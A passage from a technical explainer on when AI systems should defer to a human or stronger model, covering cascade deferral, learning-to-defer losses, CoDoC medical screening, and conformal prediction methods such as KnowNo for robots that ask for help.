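To test the assumption, researchers need to know M, which is difficult with human mentors because they rarely have time to answer every question. It is easier in a *cascade*, where a small, fast model answers the easy inputs and passes the rest to a larger model, which acts as the mentor. Researchers can run the larger model on every input.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade of two models. Let p₁(x) be the probability that the small model is right about x, and p₂(x) the probability that the large one is. The small model should hand over when

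p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

Since T = 1 − p₁ and M = 1 − p₂, this is the same as the comparison rule. The researchers also show that each wrong choice increases the expected loss by the distance between T − M and c. This increase is small for borderline inputs and large for inputs where one model is much better.

A confidence rule uses only p₁ and hands over when it is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule is as good as the best rule if ranking the inputs by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. In that case, however many inputs the agent hands over, they are the ones where the mentor helps most.

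A mentor with the same error rate on every input, as in Chow's case, meets this condition. So does a mentor who makes half as many errors as the agent on every kind of input, because the gain is then T/2, which rises with T. M can vary, but the mentor must help most on the inputs that are hardest for the agent.

Jitkrittum and colleagues compared the confidence rule with a simple form of learned deferral. They used a small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, to predict from the agent's output probabilities how much better the mentor would do. They trained it on 10,000 held-out images for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-100.

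| Test | Agent and mentor | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist mentor | MobileNet V2, trained on all of ImageNet; EfficientNet B0, trained on every dog image and a share of the others | The share of other images: 100%, 4% or 2% | Confidence did about as well at 100%; the learned rule did better as the share fell |
| Label noise | ResNet 8 and ResNet 14, trained on CIFAR-100 | The number of classes with random training labels: 0, 10 or 25 | With noise, the learned rule did better at most handover rates |
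| Distribution shift | ResNet 8 and ResNet 56, trained on CIFAR-100 | The number of classes with 500 training images each: 100, 50 or 25, with 50 images for every other class | Little or no difference at 100; the learned rule gained more as the number fell |

The specialist had learned to recognize 119 breeds and other classes of dog. When the agent had low confidence about, for example, a picture of a teapot, the confidence rule sent the picture to the specialist, which was even less likely to be right. The learned rule handed over mainly pictures of dogs.

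The shift test used equal numbers of images from every class, although the models had trained on very few examples of some classes. The larger model did better on these rare classes, and the learned rule sent it the images from them.

An agent can't always fix the problem by asking the mentor how confident it is. In the experiments, the specialist trained only on dogs could be highly confident about images that contained no dog, so a rule that compared the two models' confidence could send it the wrong images. Such a rule would also require querying the mentor about every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

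### Why noisy labels waste handovers

Suppose a quarter of the images have labels chosen completely at random from 100 possibilities. Both models are right on about 1% of these images, however good they are, so T and M are both 0.99. Handing over doesn't reduce the expected loss but still adds c.

But 0.99 is also the highest expected loss in the collection, so a confidence rule hands these images over first. If the mentor has time for a quarter of all images, the mentor may spend all of that time on images where it can't help. The agent then keeps an image where it is right 60% of the time and the mentor 80%, because its expected loss there is only 0.40. Handing this image over would have cut the expected loss by 0.20, not counting the penalty for asking.

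These are extreme cases of request 1 at the pharmacy, where almost all of the agent's uncertainty is aleatoric and the mentor has no side information. Jitkrittum and colleagues report that their learned rules could leave images with extremely low agent confidence to the agent and hand over others instead. A single threshold on confidence can't do this, because it always hands over the least confident cases. A rule that thresholds E alone could also avoid handing over the noisy images if its estimate of E stayed low despite the noise.

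The same weakness appeared outside the artificial tests. On a version of Mini-ImageNet with a 60% noise rate, the learned rule clearly beat confidence for a cascade of two ResNet-10 networks of different widths.

Confidence still did well on standard ImageNet, where both models had trained on every class, possibly because A and E rise together on these images. Paplhám and colleagues note that the two can be strongly correlated, for instance when a model makes most of its errors on ambiguous inputs. When they are, ranking images by T gives a similar order to ranking them by E, the gain from handing over to a mentor that knows the true distribution.

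When the specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, however, its strengths were harder to predict, and a learned rule that fitted its training images well failed on new ones. If nothing the agent observes helps to predict M, its best estimate of M for every input is the mentor's average loss. The agent then expects the same loss from every handover, so Chow's rule is the best it can use.

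## Learned deferral: fitting the rule to the mentor's own errors

An agent can often learn which cases its mentor helps with from a record of the mentor's past answers. Researchers call this *learning to defer*. Each case in the record includes the agent's inputs x, the correct answer y and the mentor's answer m. The record doesn't have to include anything else the mentor saw.

### The loss and its best rule

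Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together, a classifier h that gives the agent's own answer and a deference rule (their "rejector") that decides whether to use it. If asking is free, the loss on one case is

- [h(x) ≠ y] if the agent acts,
- [m ≠ y] if it hands over,

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The average over all cases is the error rate of the agent and mentor as a team.

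With no fee, the comparison rule becomes:

hand over when **p(x) ≥ max ηₖ(x)**,

where p(x) is the probability that the mentor is right given x, and ηₖ(x) is the probability that answer k is correct.

### A loss that a network can minimize

A network can't learn directly from a count of errors, because a tiny change to its weights usually leaves the count the same. Developers instead minimize a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. The network gives every option a positive score q, and the scores add up to 1. The loss on one case is

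−log q(y) − [m = y] log q(hand over).

Raising the score of the correct answer always lowers the loss. Raising the handover score lowers it only if the mentor was right.

Suppose the pharmacy's record holds 100 requests like request 3, where the patient is standing at the counter. Renewing was right in 70 of them and refusing in 30, and the pharmacist was right in 95. The total loss is

−70 log q(renew) − 30 log q(refuse) − 95 log q(hand over).

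A sum like this is lowest when the scores are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 195, so the best scores are 0.36 for renewing, 0.15 for refusing and 0.49 for handing over. The agent hands over because that option has the highest score.

For 100 online requests like request 1, the pharmacist sees only the record and is right in 70. Renewing and handing over then both score 0.41. Later versions of the loss subtract the fee from the handover weight. With a fee of 0.05 per request, the weight falls from 70 to 65. Renewing then scores 0.42 and handing over scores 0.39, so the agent renews.

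### Why the rule needs no decomposition

This calculation does not depend on why the agent would be wrong. In both groups of requests, 30 out of 100 outcomes go against the obvious decision, and from the agent's viewpoint that is chance. The agent hands over one group and keeps the other because the pharmacist's results differ between them. The agent therefore hands over noisy cases exactly when the mentor does better on them than the agent would, by more than the fee.

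The same calculation applies to the images with random labels, which a confidence rule hands over first. Each of the 100 labels has the same weight as handing over, so any fee for handing over makes acting the better choice.

The rule treats the agent's ignorance the same way. If the agent's model is too simple to learn a pattern that the mentor can recognize, the record contains many errors by the agent and few by the mentor, so the agent hands over control.

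Learned deferral is still limited by what the agent can observe. In the pharmacy example, requests 2 and 4 look identical to the agent, so it can do no better than use the pharmacist's average loss on the two, 0.135. The expected gain is 0.22 − 0.135 = 0.085, more than the fee, so the agent hands over both. It also hands over request 3 and keeps request 1. The total loss is 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the best threshold on T and 0.70 for the best choices.

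### Training the agent around its mentor

A developer could also train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the mentor is right, and compare the classifier's probability of being right with the mentor's. With enough data and flexible enough models, this also gives the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the mentor's strengths.

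In one example, the cases fall into two groups and the classifier can only draw a straight line. No straight line can separate the larger group into its two classes, but the mentor is always right about that group. A line can separate most of the smaller group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and probably separates neither well. If it trains together with the deference rule, it can leave the larger group to the mentor and fit the smaller one.

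### What the guarantees cover

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimizing it perfectly, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, gives the best possible rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent. But developers have limited data and choose from a limited family of models, such as linear ones.

*Realizable consistency* applies to limited families. It means that if the family contains a classifier and a deference rule that make no errors when combined with the mentor, minimizing the loss finds such a pair. A loss can have either property without the other.

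*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the earlier losses lack realizable consistency. In its test, the mentor was perfect in one region and a straight line separated the classes everywhere else. A linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together have made no errors, but none of the earlier methods tested found a good pair.

They also proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Without a mentor, a fast algorithm can find a line that separates two classes perfectly when one exists.

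Their alternative loss is

−2 log( q(y) + [m = y] q(hand over) ).

Under the new loss, when the mentor is right, the network can divide the score between the correct answer and handing over in any proportion. The 2020 loss requires an even split if both the agent and the mentor are certain to be right. The new loss is realizable-consistent. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the guarantee describes the minimum of the loss, which training may never reach. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that the loss is also consistent in the general sense, which had been an open question.

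### Several mentors

With several mentors, the agent should compare its own best answer with the mentor most likely to be right about this input. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the theory to this case, where earlier losses were consistent but not realizable-consistent. They derived a family of realizable-consistent losses and proved that one member is also consistent. They also gave losses for a developer who already has a trained classifier and needs only the deference rule, but their guarantees need further assumptions when there are more than two options to choose from.

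A loss with good guarantees can still train badly. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace the problem to scoring answers and mentors as shares of a single total. If the pharmacy had three identical pharmacists instead of one, each right on about 95 of 100 requests, the weights would be 70 and 30 for the two answers and 95 for each pharmacist. The score for renewing would fall from 0.36 to 0.18, although the extra pharmacists add no new knowledge. A case that six out of eight mentors get right also counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classification. These cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and puts too little weight on those where the choice of who decides matters most.

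One earlier fix counts only the highest-scoring correct mentor in each case. Training then lowers the scores of other mentors who were also right, which can exclude a specialist who is rarely needed.

Montreuil and colleagues instead use one set of outputs for the answers and a separate output for each mentor, which estimates the probability that the mentor is right. On synthetic tasks and three real datasets, this was the only method compared that stayed stable as they added mentors. The design resembles the older approach of estimating the two probabilities separately, so a model too small to fit all the data may still have trouble specializing around its mentors.

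### Do mentors know something the agent doesn't?

Learned deferral can exploit side information without identifying it. The test by Alur and colleagues, which looks for useful human judgments among inputs that models can't tell apart, checks this more directly. For a chosen family of models, they call a group of inputs S *indistinguishable* if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every model f in the family,

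where Y is the outcome and α is small. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when there is no linear relation between them. The mentor passes the test if the mentor's prediction Ŷ covaries with the outcome within the group.

They prove that a straight-line fit to the mentor's predictions beats every model in the family, within that group, by at least

4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

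in squared error. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and a physician is right about 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If α is zero, no model can get the squared error below 0.25, but a prediction based on the physician's opinion brings it down to 0.16. The difference is 0.09, which is 4 × 0.15².

In their main medical test, eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in the same 148 X-rays. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

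| Who judged the 148 X-rays | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists' opinions contain information that the algorithms' answers don't, since the algorithms gave all these patients the same answer. But handing over the whole group would barely change the number of errors, and with radiologist 2 it would add nine. It would also replace false alarms with missed cases, which are usually worse. An agent might do better to make the decision itself, using the radiologist's opinion as another input.

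The X-ray result isn't evidence of side information either, because the radiologists saw only the images. They must have used patterns that the algorithms missed. Part of their advantage may also come from sharing habits with the five colleagues whose judgments were treated as the correct answers.

A second experiment comes closer to testing side information. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of guessers 67.3%. Even so, among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses helped predict the outcome. Alur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of emergency-room triage in which algorithms were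 more accurate on average but physicians had information that the algorithms lacked.

### CoDoC: a learned rule for medical screening

CoDoC decides whether a diagnostic model or a clinician should read a medical image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Regulations often prevent hospitals from modifying a diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and learns only the deferral rule. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image.

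The rule works as follows:

1. A developer picks a threshold. Above it the model reports disease, and below it the model reports none.
2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for those the clinicians thought were ill and those they thought were healthy.
3. At each score, it estimates how much better the clinicians would do. Above the threshold, they can only change the result by clearing a patient, so their advantage is the healthy patients they would clear minus the ill ones they would miss. Below it, their advantage is the ill patients they would catch minus the false alarms they would raise.
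4. It hands over at every score where the advantage is positive.

The developer chooses how much weight to give each kind of error. With those weights, the advantage is the gain from handing over, T − M, averaged over all patients with the same score.

For British mammograms, the researchers fitted the rule on 12,169 cases, 243 of them with cancer, and used about 48,600 more to choose between versions of it. They tested it on 25,856 women screened at two centers in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

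In the table, the first number in each pair is sensitivity, the percentage of ill patients detected, and the second is specificity, the percentage of healthy patients cleared.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| New York mammograms | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 1 → 0.47 |
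| Tuberculosis X-rays, third manufacturer's model | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 1 → 0.26 |

In the British test, recalls for further examination fell from 48 to 41 per thousand women. The paper's headline figure is 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The New York result is less certain because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka and models from five manufacturers. CoDoC improved the specificity of three models by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. It did not significantly improve on the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists.

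To see whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers fitted one to the test data itself, allowing up to ten ranges of confidence scores that triggered a handover. Even this rule gave almost no improvement. The confidence score didn't contain enough information to pick out cases where the radiologists would do better, although a rule that also used the X-ray might have found some.

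All these results come from past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which clinicians would work with the system on new patients. The simulation assumes that clinicians would have given the same opinions if they had seen only the cases CoDoC handed over, but their opinions might have differed because those cases are a different mix from the ones they normally read.

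*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading scarring of the liver. The system reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7–92.0% on the test sets. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at detecting early scarring.

### Scarce answers and changing mentors

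Learning to defer requires the mentor's answer and the correct answer for the same cases. Mozannar and colleagues note that these data are expensive. Ruggieri and Pugnana add in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025) that researchers usually have the human's answers for only a small sample. The correct answer can also remain unknown for years, as it did for the British mammograms.

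One response is to learn a simpler rule. CoDoC's rule depends on a single score, and the researchers had only 26 cancers in the New York mammograms to fit it with. In a test at another American hospital, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the clinicians. But a single-score rule can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if the clinician would help only one of them.

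A mentor's errors may also change after the developer has fitted the rule. Dvijotham and colleagues partly tested for this by applying CoDoC to British readers whose opinions it hadn't trained on. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. But these readers worked in the same screening program, so the test doesn't show what happens if readers' habits change over time.

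A developer can refit the rule as new answers come in, as long as the mentor also answers a sample of the cases the agent would normally handle itself.

### Uncertainty about the rule itself

The hardest objection is that a learned rule estimates the gain from past cases, so its estimate may be wrong for inputs unlike most of them. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that, with their image specialist, a rule that fitted its training images well failed on new ones.

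Dvijotham and colleagues illustrate the problem with synthetic data. With many different thresholds, the clinician gets every case that only the clinician gets right, and the model keeps every case that only the model gets right. These thresholds work equally well on past cases but lead to different decisions for new patients whose scores fall between the old ones. More data would show which threshold is best, so the uncertainty is epistemic, but it is about the deference rule, not the diagnosis.

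CoDoC deals with this by smoothing its estimates, so that each case also affects the estimated advantage at nearby scores. The smoothed rule did better on new patients than a direct search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 cases, and about equally well with large datasets. Smoothing fills gaps between scores in the record, but it can't help with a kind of patient who is missing from the record.

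Another response is to give the learned rule an estimate of the agent's uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) reports that this reduced the share of patients handed over from 69% to 36% in a test on diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96 with and without the estimate. The result shows that an uncertainty estimate can improve a learned rule, but it does not show that the estimate has to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

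A developer can also add a *novelty detector*, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe one that stops a medical model from making predictions about patients younger than those it trained on. Such a detector doesn't need to split a prediction's uncertainty. It can show that the record contains little information about an input, but not whether the mentor would do better.

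Suppose the pharmacy agent receives a request for a medicine missing from its record, and the pharmacist either knows the medicine, as in request 2, or doesn't, as in request 4. If the two cases are equally likely, the gain is 0.085, as before, and the agent should hand over. If the chance that the pharmacist knows the medicine is only one in five, M rises to 0.204, the gain falls to 0.016, and the agent should act.

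Even a few past answers would barely help. A pharmacist who knows the medicine would have a 96% chance of being right about it twice, but one who doesn't would still have a 56% chance. For rare cases, the decision therefore depends mostly on what the developer assumes about the mentor.

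## KnowNo: a robot that asks when its prediction set holds several actions

Unlike a learned deferral rule, *conformal prediction* needs no record of the mentor's past answers, only a score for each possible action and some past cases with known correct answers. It turns the scores into a set of actions that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to build KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

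### Scoring the options

In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences, which avoids the problem that longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities.

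The scores aren't reliable probabilities, because language models often give high scores to wrong answers. So the developer uses past cases to find out how low a correct action's score can be.

### Setting the threshold

*Split conformal prediction* uses a calibration set, a group of cases that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the set has 99 cases, a person has marked the correct option in each, and the target is 90%.

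1. For each case, calculate a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if necessary. Call it q, and suppose it is 0.82.
4. In a new case, include every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q, which is 0.18.

Here is how the rule treats four invented instructions:

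| Instruction | Confidence in the five options | Options in the set | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | act |
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48, 0.40, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 2 | ask |
| "Put the sponge away" | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | ask |
| "Tidy the counter" | 0.50, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1 | act |

The last two rows show that the size of the set doesn't measure expected loss. If the confidences were accurate, the robot's best guess would be wrong a fifth of the time about the sponge and half the time about the counter, yet it asks only about the sponge. This can't happen with two possible answers, because the rule is then the same as asking whenever the top probability is below a threshold.

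### Why the set contains the correct action

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

The new case also has a nonconformity score, although the robot can't calculate it without knowing the correct option. If we sort this score together with the 99 calibration scores, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. The set leaves out the correct option only if the new score is higher than q, which puts it above at least 90 of the calibration scores, in one of positions 91 to 100. The probability of this is 10 in 100, so the set contains the correct option 90% of the time.

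This argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, and it doesn't require splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, although the prediction sets would then be large and the robot would ask for help nearly all the time.

Ren and colleagues turn coverage into a success rate by assuming that the person always chooses the correct option when it is in the set. The robot then fails only if the correct option is missing. In that case, the robot takes the wrong action if the set has one member, and the person stops it if the set has several.

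The 90% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage for a particular calibration set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets meet the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating at about 89%.

### Tasks with several steps

The steps of a task aren't exchangeable because each action changes what the robot sees next, so KnowNo treats each whole task as one case. If the model's confidence in the correct option is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 over three steps, the confidence for the task is the lowest value, 0.3. The developer calibrates on these task confidences and uses the resulting threshold at every step.

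If the lowest confidence is above the threshold, so are all the others. The sets for every step therefore contain the correct options in at least the target share of tasks. Calibration assumes that every earlier step was correct, which also holds in use as long as the sets contain the correct options and the person chooses well. The lowest confidence tends to be lower in longer tasks, which lowers the threshold and leads to more questions.

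*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of robots. Each robot has its own prediction set and can ask other robots or a person for help.

### Experiments with KnowNo

Most of the experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. In a simulation, a robot arm moved colored blocks and bowls around a table. Instructions had an ambiguous description ("receptacle" for a bowl), number ("a few blocks") or position ("next to the green bowl", from someone who cared which side). Each method was tested in 200 trials for each type of ambiguity, and KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85%.

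The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes the target, so it works only if the confidences are accurate. Another baseline runs the model 20 times with different prompts and counts its answers. It did well at some error levels, but it took 20 times as much computation and sometimes never produced the correct option. Of two other baselines, one prompts the model to write out the set and the other prompts it to state whether it is certain. Neither lets the user choose an error rate.

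Ren and colleagues also tested real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model was given. Another worked in an office kitchen, where the instructions included the microwave example and "it is rotten", said about an apple and a bottle of water. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation so that they could compare how many questions each method asked.

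| Test and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

The guarantee covers the plan, not the robot's movements. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

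The robot also asked for help often, on 67% of the kitchen tasks. Its first choice was right 62% of the time, so a robot that could detect its wrong choices would have needed help on only 25% of tasks to reach 87% success. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still made correct plans 87% of the time but asked for help on 86% of tasks.

### Results with newer models

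*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) shows the same trade-off more starkly in a small model. It tested Gemma 3 1B as a planner in a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a target of 95%.

| Planner | Coverage | Steps with a question | Missions with no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned in the usual way | 98.7% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
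| Fine-tuned to keep sets small | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |

The original model often gave wrong actions high confidence, so the threshold had to be low enough to include all six actions at every step. This met the target, but the planner could never act without asking for help. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the questions, and a training penalty for including a wrong action in the set with the correct one removed some more.

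Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, used Gemini models to choose actions for a real robot arm. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its confidence, it overestimated ambiguity, and the robot could end up asking for clarification almost every time. The model did better when it first listed what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scored the actions under each one. Coverage then reached the 85% target with fewer questions, although 40 test cases per task are too few to measure coverage precisely.

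KnowNo can do much worse on harder instructions. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one clear and one ambiguous in each pair, and tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods. They reproduced KnowNo's results on its original tasks, but on the new ones the agents typically either always asked or never asked. Having the model label its best answer "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate in most cases. They used older models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3 8B, so newer ones might do better.

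### When some errors cost more than others

Under a coverage target, every wrong action counts equally. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that limits the expected loss instead. The method works whenever a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case.

Suppose an agent hands over every request whose score is above a threshold λ. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on past case i, B the largest possible loss and α the highest average loss the developer will accept. With n past cases, the method picks the highest λ for which

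(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof again uses exchangeability. B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. If we knew that loss and used it instead of B, the formula would allow a threshold at least as high, and the average loss over all n + 1 cases would be at most α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case would also be at most α. The actual threshold, computed with B, is at least as strict, so its expected loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 when the correct option is missing from a set and 0 otherwise, the method gives the same threshold as before.

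In the earlier example, a wrong decision carries a loss of 1 for a skin cream and 100 for a blood thinner. The pharmacy has 999 past requests and wants an average loss of at most 0.25 from the agent's own decisions. A handover counts as a loss of 0. The counts are invented.

| Handed over | Errors with the cream | Errors with the blood thinner | Total loss | (Total + 100) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
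| 10% | 40 | 3 | 340 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 30 | 1 | 130 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.11 |

Of these three thresholds, the agent should use the one that hands over 25% of requests. A 5% limit on the error rate would have allowed the threshold in the first row, where the agent makes only 43 errors but three of them involve the blood thinner. As before, the score should be the agent's estimate of T rather than its confidence.

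The agent needs a lot of data when losses can be large. With only 99 past requests, B would add 1 to the average, and the agent would have to hand every request to the mentor.

Counting a handover as 0 ignores the mentor's errors. If the developer includes them, a stricter threshold can increase the loss on cases where the mentor does worse than the agent, and the proof no longer works. A related method, *Learn then Test*, avoids this problem by testing each threshold separately. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to simulated robot arms:

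1. Run complete tasks with each of K thresholds. The mentor, a separately trained "expert" policy, takes over whenever the robot asks.
2. Count the failures. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Keep the threshold if that probability is at most δ/K, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
4. From the thresholds that pass, choose the one with the fewest questions.

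For example, with 200 tasks, a 20% limit on failures, ten thresholds and δ = 0.1, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most about 26 tasks (13%). The mentor takes part in these runs, so the mentor's mistakes count towards the limit.

The robots met their target in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. With one robot model, success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when the mentor took over at 49% of steps. Handing over the same share of steps at random gave 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from choosing when to ask. A prediction of how far the robot's action would be from the mentor's determined when to ask. This predicted distance is closer to the gain from handing over than the robot's confidence is.

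### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over all cases. If 2% of cases are dangerous and the set misses the correct action in every one of them, overall coverage can still be 90%, with about 92% coverage on the rest. Ivanova and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. They calibrated on equal numbers of clear and ambiguous tasks, and the methods generally captured what the user wanted less often on the ambiguous ones.

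A developer can calibrate separately for a dangerous group of cases, but a 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases from that group. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every option, so the agent always asks. If the group makes up 2% of all cases, collecting 99 of them takes about 5,000 cases. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses separate calibration to limit how often a system rewords a robot's instructions when rewording wouldn't help.

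Like the guarantees for selective prediction, this one no longer holds when new cases come from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues moved their fine-tuned planner to smaller grids with different objects and kept the old threshold. Coverage was 98.1% over 80 missions, still above the target. But the planner completed more missions without help than before, which suggests the new missions were easier.

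An agent can cause a shift by learning from its mentor. Liu and colleagues add the mentor's corrections to the robot's memory, which changes both its actions and its scores, so they have to recalibrate on fresh tasks after every update. Gathering more evidence can cause the same problem. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports that the guarantee broke on almost every split of the data when a model could take another look at an image and the calibration didn't account for it. Another way to handle shift is to use online methods that adjust the threshold after each answer.

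Finally, the prediction set contains no information about M. In the pharmacy example, the second option has a probability above 0.18 in all four requests, so with the threshold used earlier the agent would always ask, even about request 1, where the pharmacist is wrong almost as often as the agent. The success rate is guaranteed only if the mentor chooses correctly, and that assumption fails there.

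Even occasional mistakes by the mentor matter when the robot asks often. If the person in the kitchen had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the failure rate could have risen by up to 6.7 percentage points. The robot may also ask needlessly. If someone asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite, the robot will still ask which one to bring if its prediction set contains both.

### Questions that the speaker can answer

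The assumption about the mentor is most plausible when instructions are ambiguous, because the mentor is the person who gave them. Suppose someone asks for coffee in a mug, and the robot finds a ceramic mug and a glass one. From more data, the robot could learn how often people prefer each, but not which one this person wants. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) classifies ambiguity in the environment as aleatoric, "irreducible even with infinite data".

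If the two mugs are equally likely and a wrong choice has a loss of 1, T and A are both 0.5 and E is 0. A robot that asks only when E is high would pick a mug at random. But the speaker knows which mug they want, so M is 0 and the gain from asking is 0.5. KnowNo asks because both mugs are in its prediction set.

The *AmbiK* tasks even reverse the usual advice about which kind of uncertainty to ask about. Ivanova and colleagues want a robot to ask about preferences, such as the choice of mug, which its training can't settle, but not about common sense, such as which appliance to use for toasting bread. A robot that doesn't know which appliance to use has epistemic uncertainty that the user could resolve immediately, but people would find such questions annoying. Under the comparison rule, the gain from asking may be large in both cases, but the annoyance weighs more heavily against asking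 about the toaster.

A robot may also understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out, and then a spoken answer does not help. Yuan and colleagues handle this case by predicting the results of ten possible movements and adding "none of the above" to the options. The robot asks what the user meant if the prediction set contains several options, and asks the user to take over and correct its movements if the set contains only "none of the above".

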